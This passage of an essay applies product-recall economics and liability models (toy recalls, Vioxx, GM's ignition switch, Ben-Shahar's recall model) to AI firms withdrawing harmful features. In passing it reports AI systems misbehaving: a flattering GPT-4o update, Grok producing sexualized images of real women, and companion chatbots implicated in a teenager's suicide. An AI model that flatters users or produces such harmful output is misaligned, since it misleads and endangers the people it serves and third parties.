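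Two cases show which other toys parents avoided. RC2 recalled Thomas the Tank Engine wooden trains and accessories, and Mattel recalled toys including Dora the Explorer figures. The numbers below compare sales in the last quarter of the year with sales in the first, to allow for toys that were already gaining or losing popularity.

| Toys | Change in adjusted Christmas sales, 2006 to 2007 |
|---|---|
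| RC2's Thomas vehicles | −58.5% |
| Other firms' Thomas vehicles | −42.9% |
| Mattel's Dora figures and playsets | −53% |
| Other firms' Dora toys of different types | More than +40% |
| All infant and preschool toys | −25% |

Most Thomas toys are trains or go with trains, so parents had reason to think the other toys shared the recalled ones' problem, or may have confused the two. Dora toys include umbrellas and a play kitchen, and parents seem to have bought those instead of the figures. In both cases, parents responded more to how similar the toys were than to who made them.

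Large firms with a wide range of toys had an advantage. Mattel had 12 recalls in 2007, but its adjusted Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys fell 18%, a smaller drop than in the market as a whole. RC2 depended heavily on toy vehicles and had fewer other products to rely on. Parents may also not have known that Mattel makes Fisher-Price toys.

News coverage mattered too. Freedman and colleagues found no effect on sales when fewer than ten articles mentioned a recall in the following month. They found a clear drop when more than 100 did, but all of those recalls were Mattel's, so the drop may be partly due to the company rather than the coverage.

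Investors' reaction was harder to detect. For 13 recalls by publicly traded toy makers in 2007, the two-day abnormal return averaged −0.09%, indistinguishable from zero. Yet between late May and the end of the year, shares of toy makers with recalls fell 25.6%, compared with 7.6% for those without. Freedman and colleagues concluded that investors had gradually recognized an industry-wide problem. An event study covering only a few days can miss losses that build up over months.

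### Customers who come back, and rivals who gain

Some customers keep buying the same product after it is recalled. Byun, Duhan and Dass (2020) followed loyalty-card holders at six stores through 31 recalls. Of the 1,919 customers who had bought a recalled product in the three months before its recall, 1,191 (62%) bought it again in the three months after.

Admitting fault may make recovery harder. Astvansh and colleagues summarize a study of 60 consumer goods recalls in Britain and the Netherlands. Extra advertising helped a recalling brand regain market share, but less so if the brand had accepted blame. Borah and Tellis (2016) found that online complaints about one car model hurt other models, including competitors'. The effect was stronger when the recalling brand apologized in its advertisements. Firms that know of such results may prefer to withdraw silently.

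A recall can help competitors or hurt them. *Product Recalls and Security Prices*, a study of 1,460 recalls in the United States from 1990 to 2014, found that competitors' shares rose in the short term. By contrast, toy makers without recalls lost sales in 2007 because the lead paint in the recalled toys came from a practice common to the whole industry. Customers who blame one firm for a fault can switch to another, but those who blame the industry may stop buying altogether.

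Both reactions are possible with AI. A customer who objected to Grok's sexualized images could easily switch, since competing systems refused to make such images in Reuters' tests. A false medical answer may be more like the lead paint, since customers may suspect that every chatbot makes such mistakes.

### Investors and AI incidents

Event studies of AI incidents have begun to appear. In *Are companies better off with AI?*, Song, Deng and Wang (2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at publicly traded companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. The sample is about as large as those in several of the recall studies.

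*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports a far larger figure, an average short-term loss of 21.04% at five US firms. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. The five-firm average is not a reliable guide to AI incidents in general, because two of the firms could have lost more than half their value while the other three lost nothing. Losses that large would probably have other causes as well.

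Both studies measure the reaction to an incident, but a firm deciding whether to withdraw a feature needs to know how investors will react to the withdrawal. Suppose a company's shares fall 2% when newspapers report the harm, then rise 0.5% when the company withdraws the feature. The rise means investors welcomed the withdrawal, even though the incident lowered the share price overall. If the shares instead fall another 0.5%, investors care more about the lost revenue or the admission of a problem than about the benefits of withdrawing the feature. An event study would have to treat the two dates separately, which is difficult when a firm acts within a day, as Google did with its Earth image generator.

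Usage and subscription figures would show customers' reactions more directly. Researchers would need them by week and by product, since in the totals, new users of one feature can hide the loss of people who left over another. They would also need a comparison group, such as similar users in a country where the firm kept the feature.

### Why the pressure on AI firms may be weak

The toy recalls led to lost sales because parents were protecting their own children. Many people harmed by AI features aren't customers, and paying customers may not know about the harm or may be causing it. The women whose photographs Grok altered could not stop it by canceling a subscription, and many of the experts whose names Grammarly used may never have paid for it.

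A feature may also be a tiny part of the company that owns it. An incident that costs a $1.5 trillion company $1 billion lowers its value by 0.07%. If its shares ordinarily move by 1.5% a day, neither investors nor researchers could detect that loss, although $1 billion would bankrupt many smaller firms. So if a large company's shares show no visible effect, this is only weak evidence that an incident cost it nothing.

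Some AI developers had no public share price when their products caused trouble. OpenAI was privately held when it rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update, and so was xAI when users posted large numbers of Grok's images on X. Investors in private companies can still demand changes or refuse to put in more money, but they do so less often and out of public view. Researchers studying the toy recalls also lacked share prices in many cases, because the companies named were not publicly traded.

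Customers may like the trait that does the harm. Users in OpenAI's test seemed to prefer the flattering version of GPT-4o, and some users later protested at losing GPT-4o itself. The lead in a toy's paint adds nothing to a child's enjoyment, so the customer loses little by switching to a safe replacement. Removing flattery from a chatbot, however, can make it less attractive to the people the flattery puts at risk. If it does, a firm that follows its customers' wishes will keep the harmful version.

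### Buyers and partners with more leverage

Business customers, advertisers and app stores could put more pressure on AI firms than individual users can. A company that spends $5 million a year on an AI service provides about as much revenue as 20,000 people paying $20 a month. It can also write safety requirements into its contract and test the programming interface before renewing. But a business that uses a model to summarize invoices has little reason to check whether the same model will alter photographs to make people appear nude.

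Advertisers can leave a social network without giving up any AI tool they use themselves. They worry mainly that their advertisements will appear beside offensive posts, so they have most reason to demand that the firm clean up the public feed. That would reduce a real harm, but it could also encourage a cosmetic withdrawal, because advertisers have less reason to object to images made in a separate app, which never appear next to an advertisement.

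Apple and Google have leverage over the separate app because they control the usual ways of installing software on a phone. A threat to remove the app puts all of its revenue from new phone users at risk, not just the revenue from one feature. Removal would still leave the website and installed copies available, so the threat is most useful if the store demands that the firm fix the model they all use, and then checks that it has.

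## How fear of lawsuits can delay a withdrawal

In Rupp and Taylor's model, the prospect of paying compensation makes a carmaker recall a dangerous product sooner, because repairing the defect prevents accidents and the claims that would follow. But people who are already injured also learn from a recall what may have caused their injuries. Ben-Shahar (2005) showed in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, a preliminary draft dated December 2004, that this can lead a firm to keep selling a product it should withdraw.

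### Vioxx and Baycol

Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999. Over the next couple of years, early studies suggested that it might harm the heart and blood vessels, but Merck kept selling it with updated warnings. In September 2004, new results from a study of whether Vioxx could prevent cancer confirmed the risk, and Merck withdrew the drug. Only a few people had sued before the withdrawal, but thousands did soon after.

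Bayer withdrew its cholesterol drug Baycol in August 2001 because it was linked to a muscle disease. According to Ben-Shahar, nobody had sued over Baycol until then, although the label already warned of the risk. Within a year there were close to 15,000 lawsuits.

Patients often can't tell that a drug has hurt them. Ben-Shahar cites an estimate that Vioxx caused 7.5 heart attacks per 1,000 users. With at most two million users, that is up to 15,000 heart attacks, compared with about 950,000 heart attack victims a year from all causes. Until Merck withdrew the drug, a user who had a heart attack could easily have blamed diet or age.

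The new evidence of danger, rather than the withdrawals, may have prompted the lawsuits, since the evidence and the withdrawals came close together. Baycol is the stronger evidence that a withdrawal prompts lawsuits, because the earlier warning on its label had prompted none. Neither case shows that Merck or Bayer waited because it feared being sued.

### The decision to recall

In Ben-Shahar's model, a firm privately learns that a product it has been selling may be harmful. It can stop selling the product now or continue until the truth becomes public. In the model, a "recall" means stopping sales. This protects future buyers but not past ones, so it resembles a drug withdrawal more than a car repair.

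The model uses five quantities:

- *V* is the product's value to a buyer, which is also its price.
- *q* is the chance that the product is harmful.
- *H* is the harm a user suffers if it is.
- π is the chance that the harm leads to liability without a recall. It is also the share of the harm that the product really causes, since some users would have suffered the same harm anyway.
- α is past sales divided by the sales still to come before the truth is public.

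Each further sale gives society a benefit of *V* and does expected harm of π*qH*. Society is therefore better off with a recall if

*V* < π*qH*

If the firm keeps selling, it earns *V* on each future sale and expects to pay compensation to a share π of past and future victims. If it recalls the product, it earns nothing more, and Ben-Shahar assumes that every past victim then sues and wins. The firm recalls only if

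*V* − *q*π(1 + α)*H* < −*q*α*H*

which can be rearranged as

*V* < *qH*[π(1 + α) − α]

The part in brackets equals π − α(1 − π). This is less than π whenever the firm has past customers and some of their claims would otherwise fail, so the firm recalls less readily than would be best for society.

Suppose *H* is $100, *q* and π are both 0.5, and *V* is $20. A recall is better for society if the product is worth less than $25, as it is here. The firm's decision depends on how much it has already sold. The table gives its expected profit or loss for each unit of future sales.

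| Past sales relative to future sales (α) | Firm's threshold for *V* | If it keeps selling | If it recalls | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $22.50 | −$7.50 | −$5 | Recall |
| 0.5 | $12.50 | −$17.50 | −$25 | Keep selling |
| 2 | −$25 | −$55 | −$100 | Keep selling |

When α is 0.5, ending sales saves the firm $5, because each sale brings in $20 but adds $25 in expected compensation. But the recall also doubles what the firm expects to pay past victims, from $12.50 to $25, so the firm loses more on old sales than it saves on new ones. When α is 1 or more, the firm wouldn't recall even a product that earned it nothing.

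If the recall did not affect past victims' claims, the firm would owe those victims the same amount either way and could ignore their claims when deciding whether to recall. It would then recall whenever society wanted it to.

The model implies that firms become more reluctant to recall a product the longer they have sold it. California's Supreme Court suggested the opposite in 1974, reasoning that a growing liability would push a manufacturer to act. *Before It's Too Late* also implies that reluctance falls over time, because a firm has the most future sales to protect early in a product's life. Researchers could use carmakers' chronologies to compare the two models, though cars are an imperfect test because recalling them also protects existing owners.

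### Why the firm investigates too little

Ben-Shahar's second result concerns a firm that can pay for a study of whether its product is harmful. In the example, the best course without a study is a recall, which removes a safe product half the time. A conclusive study would keep the safe product on the market, so it is worth up to $10 to society per unit of future sales.

With an α of 0.5, the firm would keep selling without a study. If it learned for certain that the product was harmful, it would recall the product, because its threshold would rise to $25. But the recall would still bring claims from past victims, so the study is worth only $2.50 to the firm. With an α of 2, the firm would keep selling even if it were certain of the harm, so it would pay nothing for the study. Only the firm with few past customers, which would recall the product anyway, values the study at the full $10.

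Regulators can discourage investigation in a similar way. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and looking for possible harms before launch. A regulator can investigate only after the launch, and can fine the firm only with proof of harm. If the expected harm is moderate, an efficient regulator allows the product while the harm is unknown, so the firm's own research could only lead to a fine. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans the product unless someone establishes how harmful it is, and then imposes a fine that takes all the profit, so the firm again gains nothing by investigating.

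Figueroa and colleagues mention an OpenAI team working on long-term risks as an example of the competing demands on a firm's resources. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the company's computing resources, did not deliver them, and later disbanded the team. The paper's model mainly concerns products that firms can't easily change after they find the harm, so it applies less well to a hosted AI feature.

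### How realistic the assumptions are

Ben-Shahar assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. American courts generally judge a product's design by whether it was unreasonably unsafe, so fault matters. Ben-Shahar argues the difference between the two rules is smaller than it seems, because courts often judge a design using information that emerged after the sale. Under a fault rule, a recall can still hurt the firm by making a court more likely to find that selling the product was negligent.

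A more serious difficulty is that π stands for both the share of heart attacks the drug caused and the share of victims who can prove it caused theirs. Suppose 100 users suffer a heart attack and the drug caused 50 of them. If the firm compensates 50 people, it pays for the harm it did, and a recall that leads it to compensate all 100 makes it pay twice what it should. But suppose the drug caused all 100 heart attacks and only half the victims could prove it. The firm then pays too little without a recall and the right amount with one. Society's threshold in the example would also be $50 instead of $25, because the drug would have caused every heart attack. The firm's thresholds would stay the same, so they would be even further below society's. Ben-Shahar recognizes that undetected harm makes the problem worse.

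The model also treats a recall as a full confession, after which every past victim wins in court. In practice, some victims will never hear of the recall, some will miss the deadline to sue, and others will lose. If a recall raises the share of successful claims by only ε, the firm's threshold is *qH*(π − εα). With ε at 0.1, the firm in the example recalls when α is 0.5 but not when it is 2. Even a small rise in successful claims can therefore prevent a recall if the firm has many past customers.

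Another simplification works in the opposite direction. The firm in the model captures the product's whole value in its price, while real customers usually get some benefit they don't pay for. A firm that ignores this benefit may recall a product that society would want to keep.

The penalty for staying silent also matters. Bexis (2024), writing on a law blog strongly sympathetic to manufacturers, says that US common law, the law judges make through their decisions, imposes no duty to recall a product unless the government orders it. But the trade publication In Compliance Magazine mentions jury verdicts over products that firms should have recalled, and says that injured people can easily claim a recall was inadequate. A half-hearted recall may therefore give victims another argument against the firm.

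Courts could instead punish firms that deliberately delay by making them pay extra, or punitive, damages. Ben-Shahar doubts that courts could do this accurately, because they would have to establish what the firm knew, when it knew, and how strong the evidence was. If firms expected courts to make mistakes, some would recall safe products and others would become even more afraid to admit a problem.

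### What evidence rule 407 changes

Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence limits how a recall can be used against a firm in court. If a firm takes a safety measure after an injury, and that measure would have made the injury less likely, the victim can't use it to prove negligence or a defect. Lawyers may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was possible if the firm denies it. Most states have adopted the rule.

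Ben-Shahar first considers what would happen if the rule worked perfectly, so that a recall made past victims no more likely to win. The firm would then expect to pay them the same amount whether or not it recalled the product, and it would recall at society's threshold of $25. With an α of 0.5, a recall would cost the firm $12.50, while continuing to sell would cost it $17.50.

Victims can still learn about the recall from the news, however. Once they know what may have hurt them, their lawyers can look for other evidence. Rule 407 was already in force when Bayer withdrew Baycol and Merck withdrew Vioxx, and thousands of people sued anyway, though the rule may have reduced the number who won.

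The rule also applies only to measures taken after the injury in question. If a firm recalls a product before anyone is hurt, a customer who never hears of the recall and is injured later may be able to cite the recall in court.

### Buying products back or warning their owners

Ben-Shahar's model leaves out the fact that owners can often stop using a dangerous product. *Product Safety, Buybacks and the Post-Sale Duty to Warn* (Spier, 2011) studies a firm that learns of a danger while customers still have the product. In one of Spier's examples, the retailer Williams-Sonoma learned in 2000 that its small gas grills might catch fire or explode. It offered nearly 1,000 customers a refund of the $200 price and a $50 gift certificate, and customers returned all but two grills. Nobody had been hurt, so the recall had no past victims to alert.

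Most buybacks are less generous in Spier's model. Suppose owners' valuations of a heater are spread evenly between $20 and $120, and the firm learns that each heater will cause $60 of harm on average. The 40% of owners who value it at less than $60 should stop using it. But under strict liability they expect the firm to compensate them for any injury, so they have no reason to stop unless the firm pays them to.

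The firm's best offer is $40, which 20% of owners accept. A higher offer would bring in more heaters, but the firm would also have to pay more to people who would have accepted $40. Before the cost of contacting customers, the $40 offer saves the firm an average of $4 per customer. Society gains $6 per customer, because owners who accept are also paid more than the heater was worth to them. If it costs $5 to contact each customer, the firm does nothing, even though society would have gained from the $40 offer.

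In the model, a duty to warn solves both problems. The firm has to pay for injuries only if it failed to give a warning that was worth its cost. Customers who are warned bear any further harm themselves, so those who value the heater at less than $60 stop using it. Their stopping is worth $8 per customer, more than the $5 a warning costs, and the firm would much rather spend that $5 than face $60 in expected liability. But applying the rule exactly requires what Spier calls "heroic assumptions" that a court knows the risk, the cost of reaching customers and how much they valued the product.

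American law has moved toward such a duty. The American Law Institute, a body of legal experts, endorsed it in 1998, and more than 30 states had adopted some version by the time Spier wrote. The duty applies if the firm knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify people who are probably unaware of it, and can give them a warning they can act on. The risk must also be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

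A firm that hosts an AI feature can often meet these conditions easily, because it has its users' email addresses. But it may have no way to contact the people its users harmed, such as someone whose photograph a stranger altered.

The cost of lawsuits also affects which rule is best. Using a simplified version of Spier's model, Daughety and Reinganum (2010) found in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* that a duty to warn did best when litigation costs were moderate. Strict liability came second, and no liability came last because it gave the firm no reason to warn anyone. If lawsuits were expensive enough, however, strict liability could be worse than no liability.

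Some firms may disclose a danger even when they don't expect a lawsuit. Welling (1991), whose work Spier summarizes, modeled firms that stay in business for a long time and benefit from a reputation for honesty. A warning may reduce such a firm's sales now but make customers trust its later products. Welling found that firms would act in society's interest if they were strictly liable only when they failed to warn, provided that all consumers faced the same risk. In Spier's model, where customers differ in how much they value the product, that rule led to too many warnings.

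### Customers who ignore a recall

Courts also have to decide what a firm owes customers who ignore a recall. *Product Recall and Liability* (Hua, 2011) compares several rules. If the firm owes these customers as much as it would have without a recall, it may recall too rarely or offer them too little to cover the trouble of returning the product.

If a recall instead ends the firm's liability to customers who keep the product, more of them return it, which protects people but makes the recall more expensive. In the earlier example based on Rupp and Taylor's model, a recall paid off when 70% of owners responded. If 90% responded, repairs would cost $225 per car sold, more than the $200 in expected compensation, and the firm wouldn't recall the cars. Hua therefore concluded that ending the firm's liability could lead to more recalls or to fewer. A third option is to reduce the firm's liability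 without ending it.

Users can't keep using a hosted AI feature after the developer withdraws it, but they can keep using downloaded model weights, so Hua's problem would arise there. If a developer tells people to delete a dangerous model and some don't, a court may have to decide whether the developer is still responsible for what they do with it.

### Reducing liability after a recall

Ben-Shahar's main remedy is to reduce what a firm owes after a recall. If a recall raises the share of successful claims from 50% to 100%, courts could halve each award. In the example with an α of 0.5, the firm would then owe past victims $12.50 after a recall instead of $25, and would recall the product. A court would need to know π to set the right reduction, but could estimate it roughly from the increase in lawsuits after the recall.

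Ben-Shahar also suggests that a federal agency's approval of a product could shield the firm from claims over sales made before it received the new information. Courts would have to determine when that information arrived and keep the firm fully liable for later sales. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) also support shielding some activities from liability if they bring large benefits to people other than the firm and its customers, but favor liability when those wider benefits are small.

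One objection is that victims would receive too little. If 50 past customers each suffered $100 in harm and courts halve every award after the recall, the firm pays $2,500. If its product caused only 25 of the injuries, the firm has paid for all the harm it did, but its victims get half of what they lost and the other half of the money goes to people whose injuries had other causes. If the product caused all 50, half the harm goes uncompensated. Ben-Shahar acknowledges that victims' compensation would fall by more than the harm to them would. The defense is that fewer people would be hurt, and that firms could lower their prices or launch more useful products.

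Under Ben-Shahar's formula, higher damages can encourage recalls of newer products and discourage recalls of products with many past victims, although Ben-Shahar argues that raising liability would only make firms more reluctant to recall. If courts doubled damages both with and without a recall, the firm with an α of 0.5 would have a threshold of $25 instead of $12.50, so it would recall. The firm with an α of 2 would become even more reluctant. Spier, whose model deals with harm that a recall can still prevent, suggests that multiplying damages may help when victims struggle to link their injuries to a product.

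Liability also affects how carefully a firm designs a product before selling it. In *Ex Ante Investment, Ex Post Remedies, and Product Liability*, Chen and Hua (2012) found that greater liability makes investment in safety more rewarding because customers will buy more, but it also makes the firm do more to fix problems after the sale, which can partly replace careful design. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, they found that for AI products such as self-driving cars, setting liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm could discourage firms from giving the AI too much autonomy. Reducing liability to encourage recalls could weaken that deterrent.

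### Why AI firms may prefer silence

Withdrawing a hosted AI feature stops future harm but can't undo a bad answer or a fake image, so it fits Ben-Shahar's model better than a car recall does. An AI firm may also accumulate past victims very quickly. Suppose users make 60 million images in the four days after a feature's launch. Employees then discover a problem, and they expect journalists to find it two days later, after users have made another 20 million. α is then 3 (60 million divided by 20 million). A burst of use at launch produces a high α, especially when outsiders are likely to discover the problem soon. A large audience alone wouldn't, because it would also increase future use.

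A developer that stops an AI system before release has no past users, so α is zero. Under the model, it therefore has no reason to fear that stopping will be taken as an admission of fault. OpenAI was in that position when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

Once the harm is public, victims know about it whether or not the firm withdraws the feature. If this raises π to 0.95, the firm with an α of 2 has a threshold of $42.50 instead of −$25, so it withdraws a feature worth $20. Press coverage may therefore speed up a withdrawal by removing the legal advantage of silence as well as by damaging the firm's reputation. The legal effect probably mattered little when Meta and Google dropped their image tools, since nobody had documented serious injuries from either.

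Chat logs may also raise π. A heart attack victim can't easily show that a painkiller caused the attack, while a chatbot's dangerous advice may remain word for word in the user's account. If logs raised π from 0.5 to 0.8 for the firm with an α of 0.5, its threshold would rise from $12.50 to $35. But a log only proves what the chatbot wrote, and the victim would still have to show that the advice caused the injury. Someone whose picture a stranger altered would have no log. Liability for AI is less settled than liability for drugs, although people have sued companies such as Character.AI.

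An AI firm can also withdraw a feature silently, which Ben-Shahar's manufacturer cannot do. If past victims learn nothing new, only a share π of them still win compensation. The firm's expected results in the original example, where a recall is best for society, are then as follows.

| Choice | α = 0.5 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the feature | −$17.50 | −$55 |
| Withdraw it and admit the harm | −$25 | −$100 |
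| Withdraw it silently | −$12.50 | −$50 |

The firm does best by withdrawing the feature silently. Future users benefit because the firm no longer has a reason to delay, but fewer past victims win compensation. Fear of lawsuits may therefore affect how AI firms explain withdrawals more than when they make them.

### Google's "What People Suggest"

In March 2025, Google presented "What People Suggest," a search feature that used AI to sort health discussions from online forums into themes. Someone with arthritis, for example, could see how other patients managed to exercise. eWeek's *Google Kills AI Health Feature After Safety Backlash* (2026) reports that the feature drew criticism because its material came from ordinary internet users rather than doctors. At the launch event, Google's chief health officer wrote that the company's health updates showed AI's potential "to transform health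 outcomes across the globe," eWeek reported at the time.

Google removed the feature much more quietly. In March 2026, it confirmed to The Guardian that it had dropped the feature months earlier as part of a "broader simplification" of the search page. Schoon's *Google scraps ‘What people suggest’ feature that pulled health tips from Reddit* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the decision "had nothing to do with the quality or safety of the feature." Google said it had shared the simplification publicly, but its *Here's an update on our efforts to simplify the search results page* (2025), published on November 5, named no features. It said only that the company was phasing out some that people seldom used and that added little value.

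This fits the model, in which a firm worried about lawsuits would remove a risky health feature, give a reason unrelated to harm and avoid alerting anyone who had followed bad advice. But a firm that removed the feature only because few people used it would act the same way. Google was cutting other features at the time, including a TV season selector and the status of local bike-share stations, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Drops Support For More Structured Data Types & Search Features* (2025). Neither posed an obvious danger to health. Google announced the simplification two months before The Guardian's reports on misleading AI Overviews, so those reports can't have prompted it.

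The case for a legal motive is also weak because the reports on the removal didn't identify anyone the feature had injured. A firm has little to fear from admitting a fault if nobody has been harmed. Google hasn't published figures on how many people used the feature or any internal reports of harmful advice, which would be better evidence of why it removed the feature.

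## What courts and regulators have made AI firms do

Google could drop "What People Suggest" without reporting its reasons to a regulator. A US company that discovers a dangerous defect in a car or a toaster has to report it within days, even if it hasn't yet planned a recall. If it doesn't, it risks fines and, in the worst cases, criminal charges.

### Deadlines for reporting a defect

The 24-hour deadline for reporting hazards in household goods applies even if nobody has been hurt. A company that is unsure whether it must report may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the CPSC presumes the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have uncovered. A firm therefore gains little by dragging out its investigation, which a firm might do in the model in *Before It's Too Late*.

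Reporting a defect doesn't commit the company to a recall, and CPSC staff decide that many reported defects need no correction. CPSC generally keeps reports confidential unless it sues, reaches a settlement, makes a public safety finding or has the company's consent. In Ben-Shahar's model, firms stay silent because a recall alerts past victims. A confidential report doesn't alert them, although a later recall will.

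Carmakers' recall reports are public and must justify the limits of the recall. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) requires a manufacturer to describe how the recalled vehicles differ from similar ones it left out, and to estimate what percentage of the recalled vehicles have the defect. Under a similar rule, xAI would have had to explain in January 2026 why its payment limit left Grok's separate app open to free users.

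CPSC's Fast Track program rewards firms for acting quickly by sparing them a preliminary finding of a defect, which injured customers' lawyers could use against them. To join, a firm must immediately stop selling the product and offer a full refund or a fully tested repair or replacement, according to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*.

According to LexBlog's *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO and Swinging Hard* (2026), the CPSC now reviews every recall for late reporting, including Fast Track recalls, which it used to examine more lightly. A firm that has already missed the reporting deadline may now hesitate to come forward.

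### Fines that stop growing

NHTSA can fine a carmaker up to $27,874 for each vehicle, but no more than about $139.4 million for a related series of violations, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49*. A carmaker reaches that maximum at about 5,000 vehicles. If a defect affects 2.6 million cars, the maximum fine is about $54 per car.

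Because fines are capped, they deter short delays better than long ones. The carmaker in the earlier example gained $1 million for each month it put off a recall. With a one-in-five chance of the maximum fine, its expected fine would be about $28 million. That outweighs the gain from a two-year delay but not a three-year one, unless the longer delay also makes discovery more likely.

CPSC's limits are much lower, at $120,000 per violation and $17.15 million for a related series, according to Senator Welch's office (2026). In August 2026, two US subsidiaries of the exercise equipment maker Johnson Health Tech agreed to pay $16.875 million, close to the maximum. CPSC alleged that the firm had reported treadmill hazards late despite hundreds of incidents and dozens of injuries. The firm had already paid two penalties for similar failures, according to Feldman's (2026) *Statement of Acting Chairman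 Peter A. Feldman on $16.875 Million Civil Penalty*. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) argues that such fines are "simply the cost of doing business" for a large corporation.

### What concealment cost General Motors

General Motors eventually paid far more than a regulator's fine for the faulty ignition switch that NHTSA twice chose not to investigate. GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that the switch could slip out of position too easily, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*. In 2004 and 2005, as drivers reported engines shutting off, GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar per car. It told the public the switch posed no safety concern.

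By the spring of 2012, GM staff knew that the switch could disable the airbags and knew of several fatal crashes in which it might have done so. Some supervisors and company lawyers knew too. GM had five working days to report the defect but took about 20 months. Meanwhile, employees kept the investigation outside the normal recall process, and for about a year dealers sold used cars with GM certificates stating that the ignition systems met safety standards.

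In September 2015, GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the defect and had misled consumers. It agreed to forfeit $900 million and accept an independent monitor, and prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the criminal charges after three years if GM kept to the terms. Reuters reported that GM also set aside $575 million for private lawsuits, bringing the total to $1.475 billion. That total is more than ten times the maximum NHTSA fine at current rates, and comes to about $567 for each of the 2.6 million cars. Cho and colleagues put the cost of fixing the switch at 57 cents per vehicle.

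Counts of the deaths differ widely. GM had acknowledged 15 when it settled, Reuters gave 124, and AP's *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue* gave at least 169. Prosecutors charged no employees when they announced the settlement. Customers didn't punish GM much either, since its US sales rose 5.3% in 2014, the year of the recalls, according to Michigan Public (2015). Most of the pressure came from prosecutors and victims' lawyers, years after the decisions at issue.

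### When announcing an investigation backfires

NHTSA announces the defect investigations it opens so that car buyers can take them into account. Its British counterpart tells the public about a suspected defect only after confirming it. Cho and colleagues used game theory to compare how the two policies affect a carmaker's willingness to report.

In their model, a manufacturer privately receives a sign that its car may be defective and decides whether to report it. If it does, the regulator decides whether to investigate immediately. If it doesn't, drivers' complaints may still lead to an investigation later, especially if the defect is very harmful. The regulator may then discover the cover-up and impose a penalty.

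The researchers illustrated the model with figures based on Toyota's recalls for unintended acceleration. Their example leaves out production costs. The car sells for $2,000 and buyers' valuations are spread evenly up to $4,000, so half of potential buyers buy it. If the regulator announces an investigation into a defect with an expected harm of $125 per car, every buyer values the car $125 less and only about 47% buy, which cuts sales by 6.25% during the investigation. If the investigation lasts a fifth of the car's time on the market, the firm loses 1.25% of its total revenue, even if the investigation finds nothing wrong. The firm loses no sales under the British policy.

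Under both policies, manufacturers hide defects that probably exist but would do only moderate harm, because the regulator may never look into them. Under the American policy, they also hide some more harmful defects when they are less sure the defects exist. With the Toyota figures, an American firm may cover up a defect with expected harm of up to $227 per car, compared with $112 for a British firm. The American limit falls to $165 if buyers correctly judge how likely the defect is.

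The British policy was better for society as a whole in the Toyota example, but that measure includes the carmaker's profits. The American policy often led to less harm to drivers, partly because fewer people bought a car under investigation. A regulator that cares mainly about injuries could reasonably keep announcing its investigations.

These results come from a model, not from a comparison of how British and American carmakers behaved. Cho and colleagues note that the best-known recent cover-ups, including GM's and Toyota's, came to light in the United States, but American prosecutors may be better at finding them. The researchers suggest compromises, such as keeping an investigation confidential only when the possible harm is large, or announcing only investigations that reach a second, more thorough phase.

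### The Character.AI lawsuit

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters, including ones other users have made. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using it in April 2023 and became deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. He died by suicide on February 28, 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the chatbot. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology.

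On May 21, 2025, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) to proceed. The judge assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as courts do at that stage, so she didn't decide what caused Sewell's death.

The company argued that its app was a service, not a product, which would have defeated the product liability claims. Courts generally don't treat words and ideas as products, and they disagree about whether online platforms are products. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product when an injured person claimed that its design had distracted a driver. Garcia complained about what the chatbots wrote, but also that the app didn't confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content, and that its characters imitated human mannerisms. The judge in Garcia's case reasoned similarly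 to the Florida court in the Lyft case, holding that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from design defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app."

The judge also declined to hold, at that stage, that a chatbot's output is speech, which the US Constitution would protect. The judge found that by releasing the app, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. The ruling drew attention to things the company could change, especially its age checks.

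The company had already changed the app several times by then. The table lists its main changes alongside the outside events that came just before them.

| Date | Outside pressure | Company's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | Suicide-prevention messages, reminders of time spent and changes to limit sensitive content for minors |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue | A separate model for teenagers and a promise of parental controls |
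| May 2025 | The judge allows Garcia's case to proceed | No comparable change right away |
| September 2025 | An FTC inquiry, new lawsuits and a Senate hearing | |
| October 2025 | California adopts a law on companion chatbots; senators propose banning them for minors | On October 29, the company announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 25, 2025 | | The ban takes full effect |

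One of the September lawsuits came from the parents of a 13-year-old Colorado girl who died in November 2023, before Sewell did. At the Senate hearing, Garcia (2025) objected that the chatbots' memory "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids."

### Why Character.AI acted when it did

The first two sets of changes each came within days of a lawsuit, so the suits probably explain their timing. The company can't have built these features in a day, so it may have prepared them because it expected to be sued, or held them back until it needed good news.

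The suits explain the ban on open-ended chat less well. The company announced it just over a year after Garcia sued and five months after the ruling. By the fall of 2025, regulators and lawmakers had taken an interest. The announcement came 48 days after the FTC began its inquiry and one day after the senators introduced their bill. If a ban was coming anyway, the company gave up little by acting first.

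In its announcement, the company mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. This is weak evidence that the lawsuits mattered less, because a company being sued has good reason not to present a safety measure as a response to the claims. Lawsuits may also have had an indirect effect. Seven states introduced bills on AI chatbots in their 2025 sessions. The Center for Humane Technology, which supports Garcia's side, attributes the bills partly to cases like hers in its *Litigation Case Study*.

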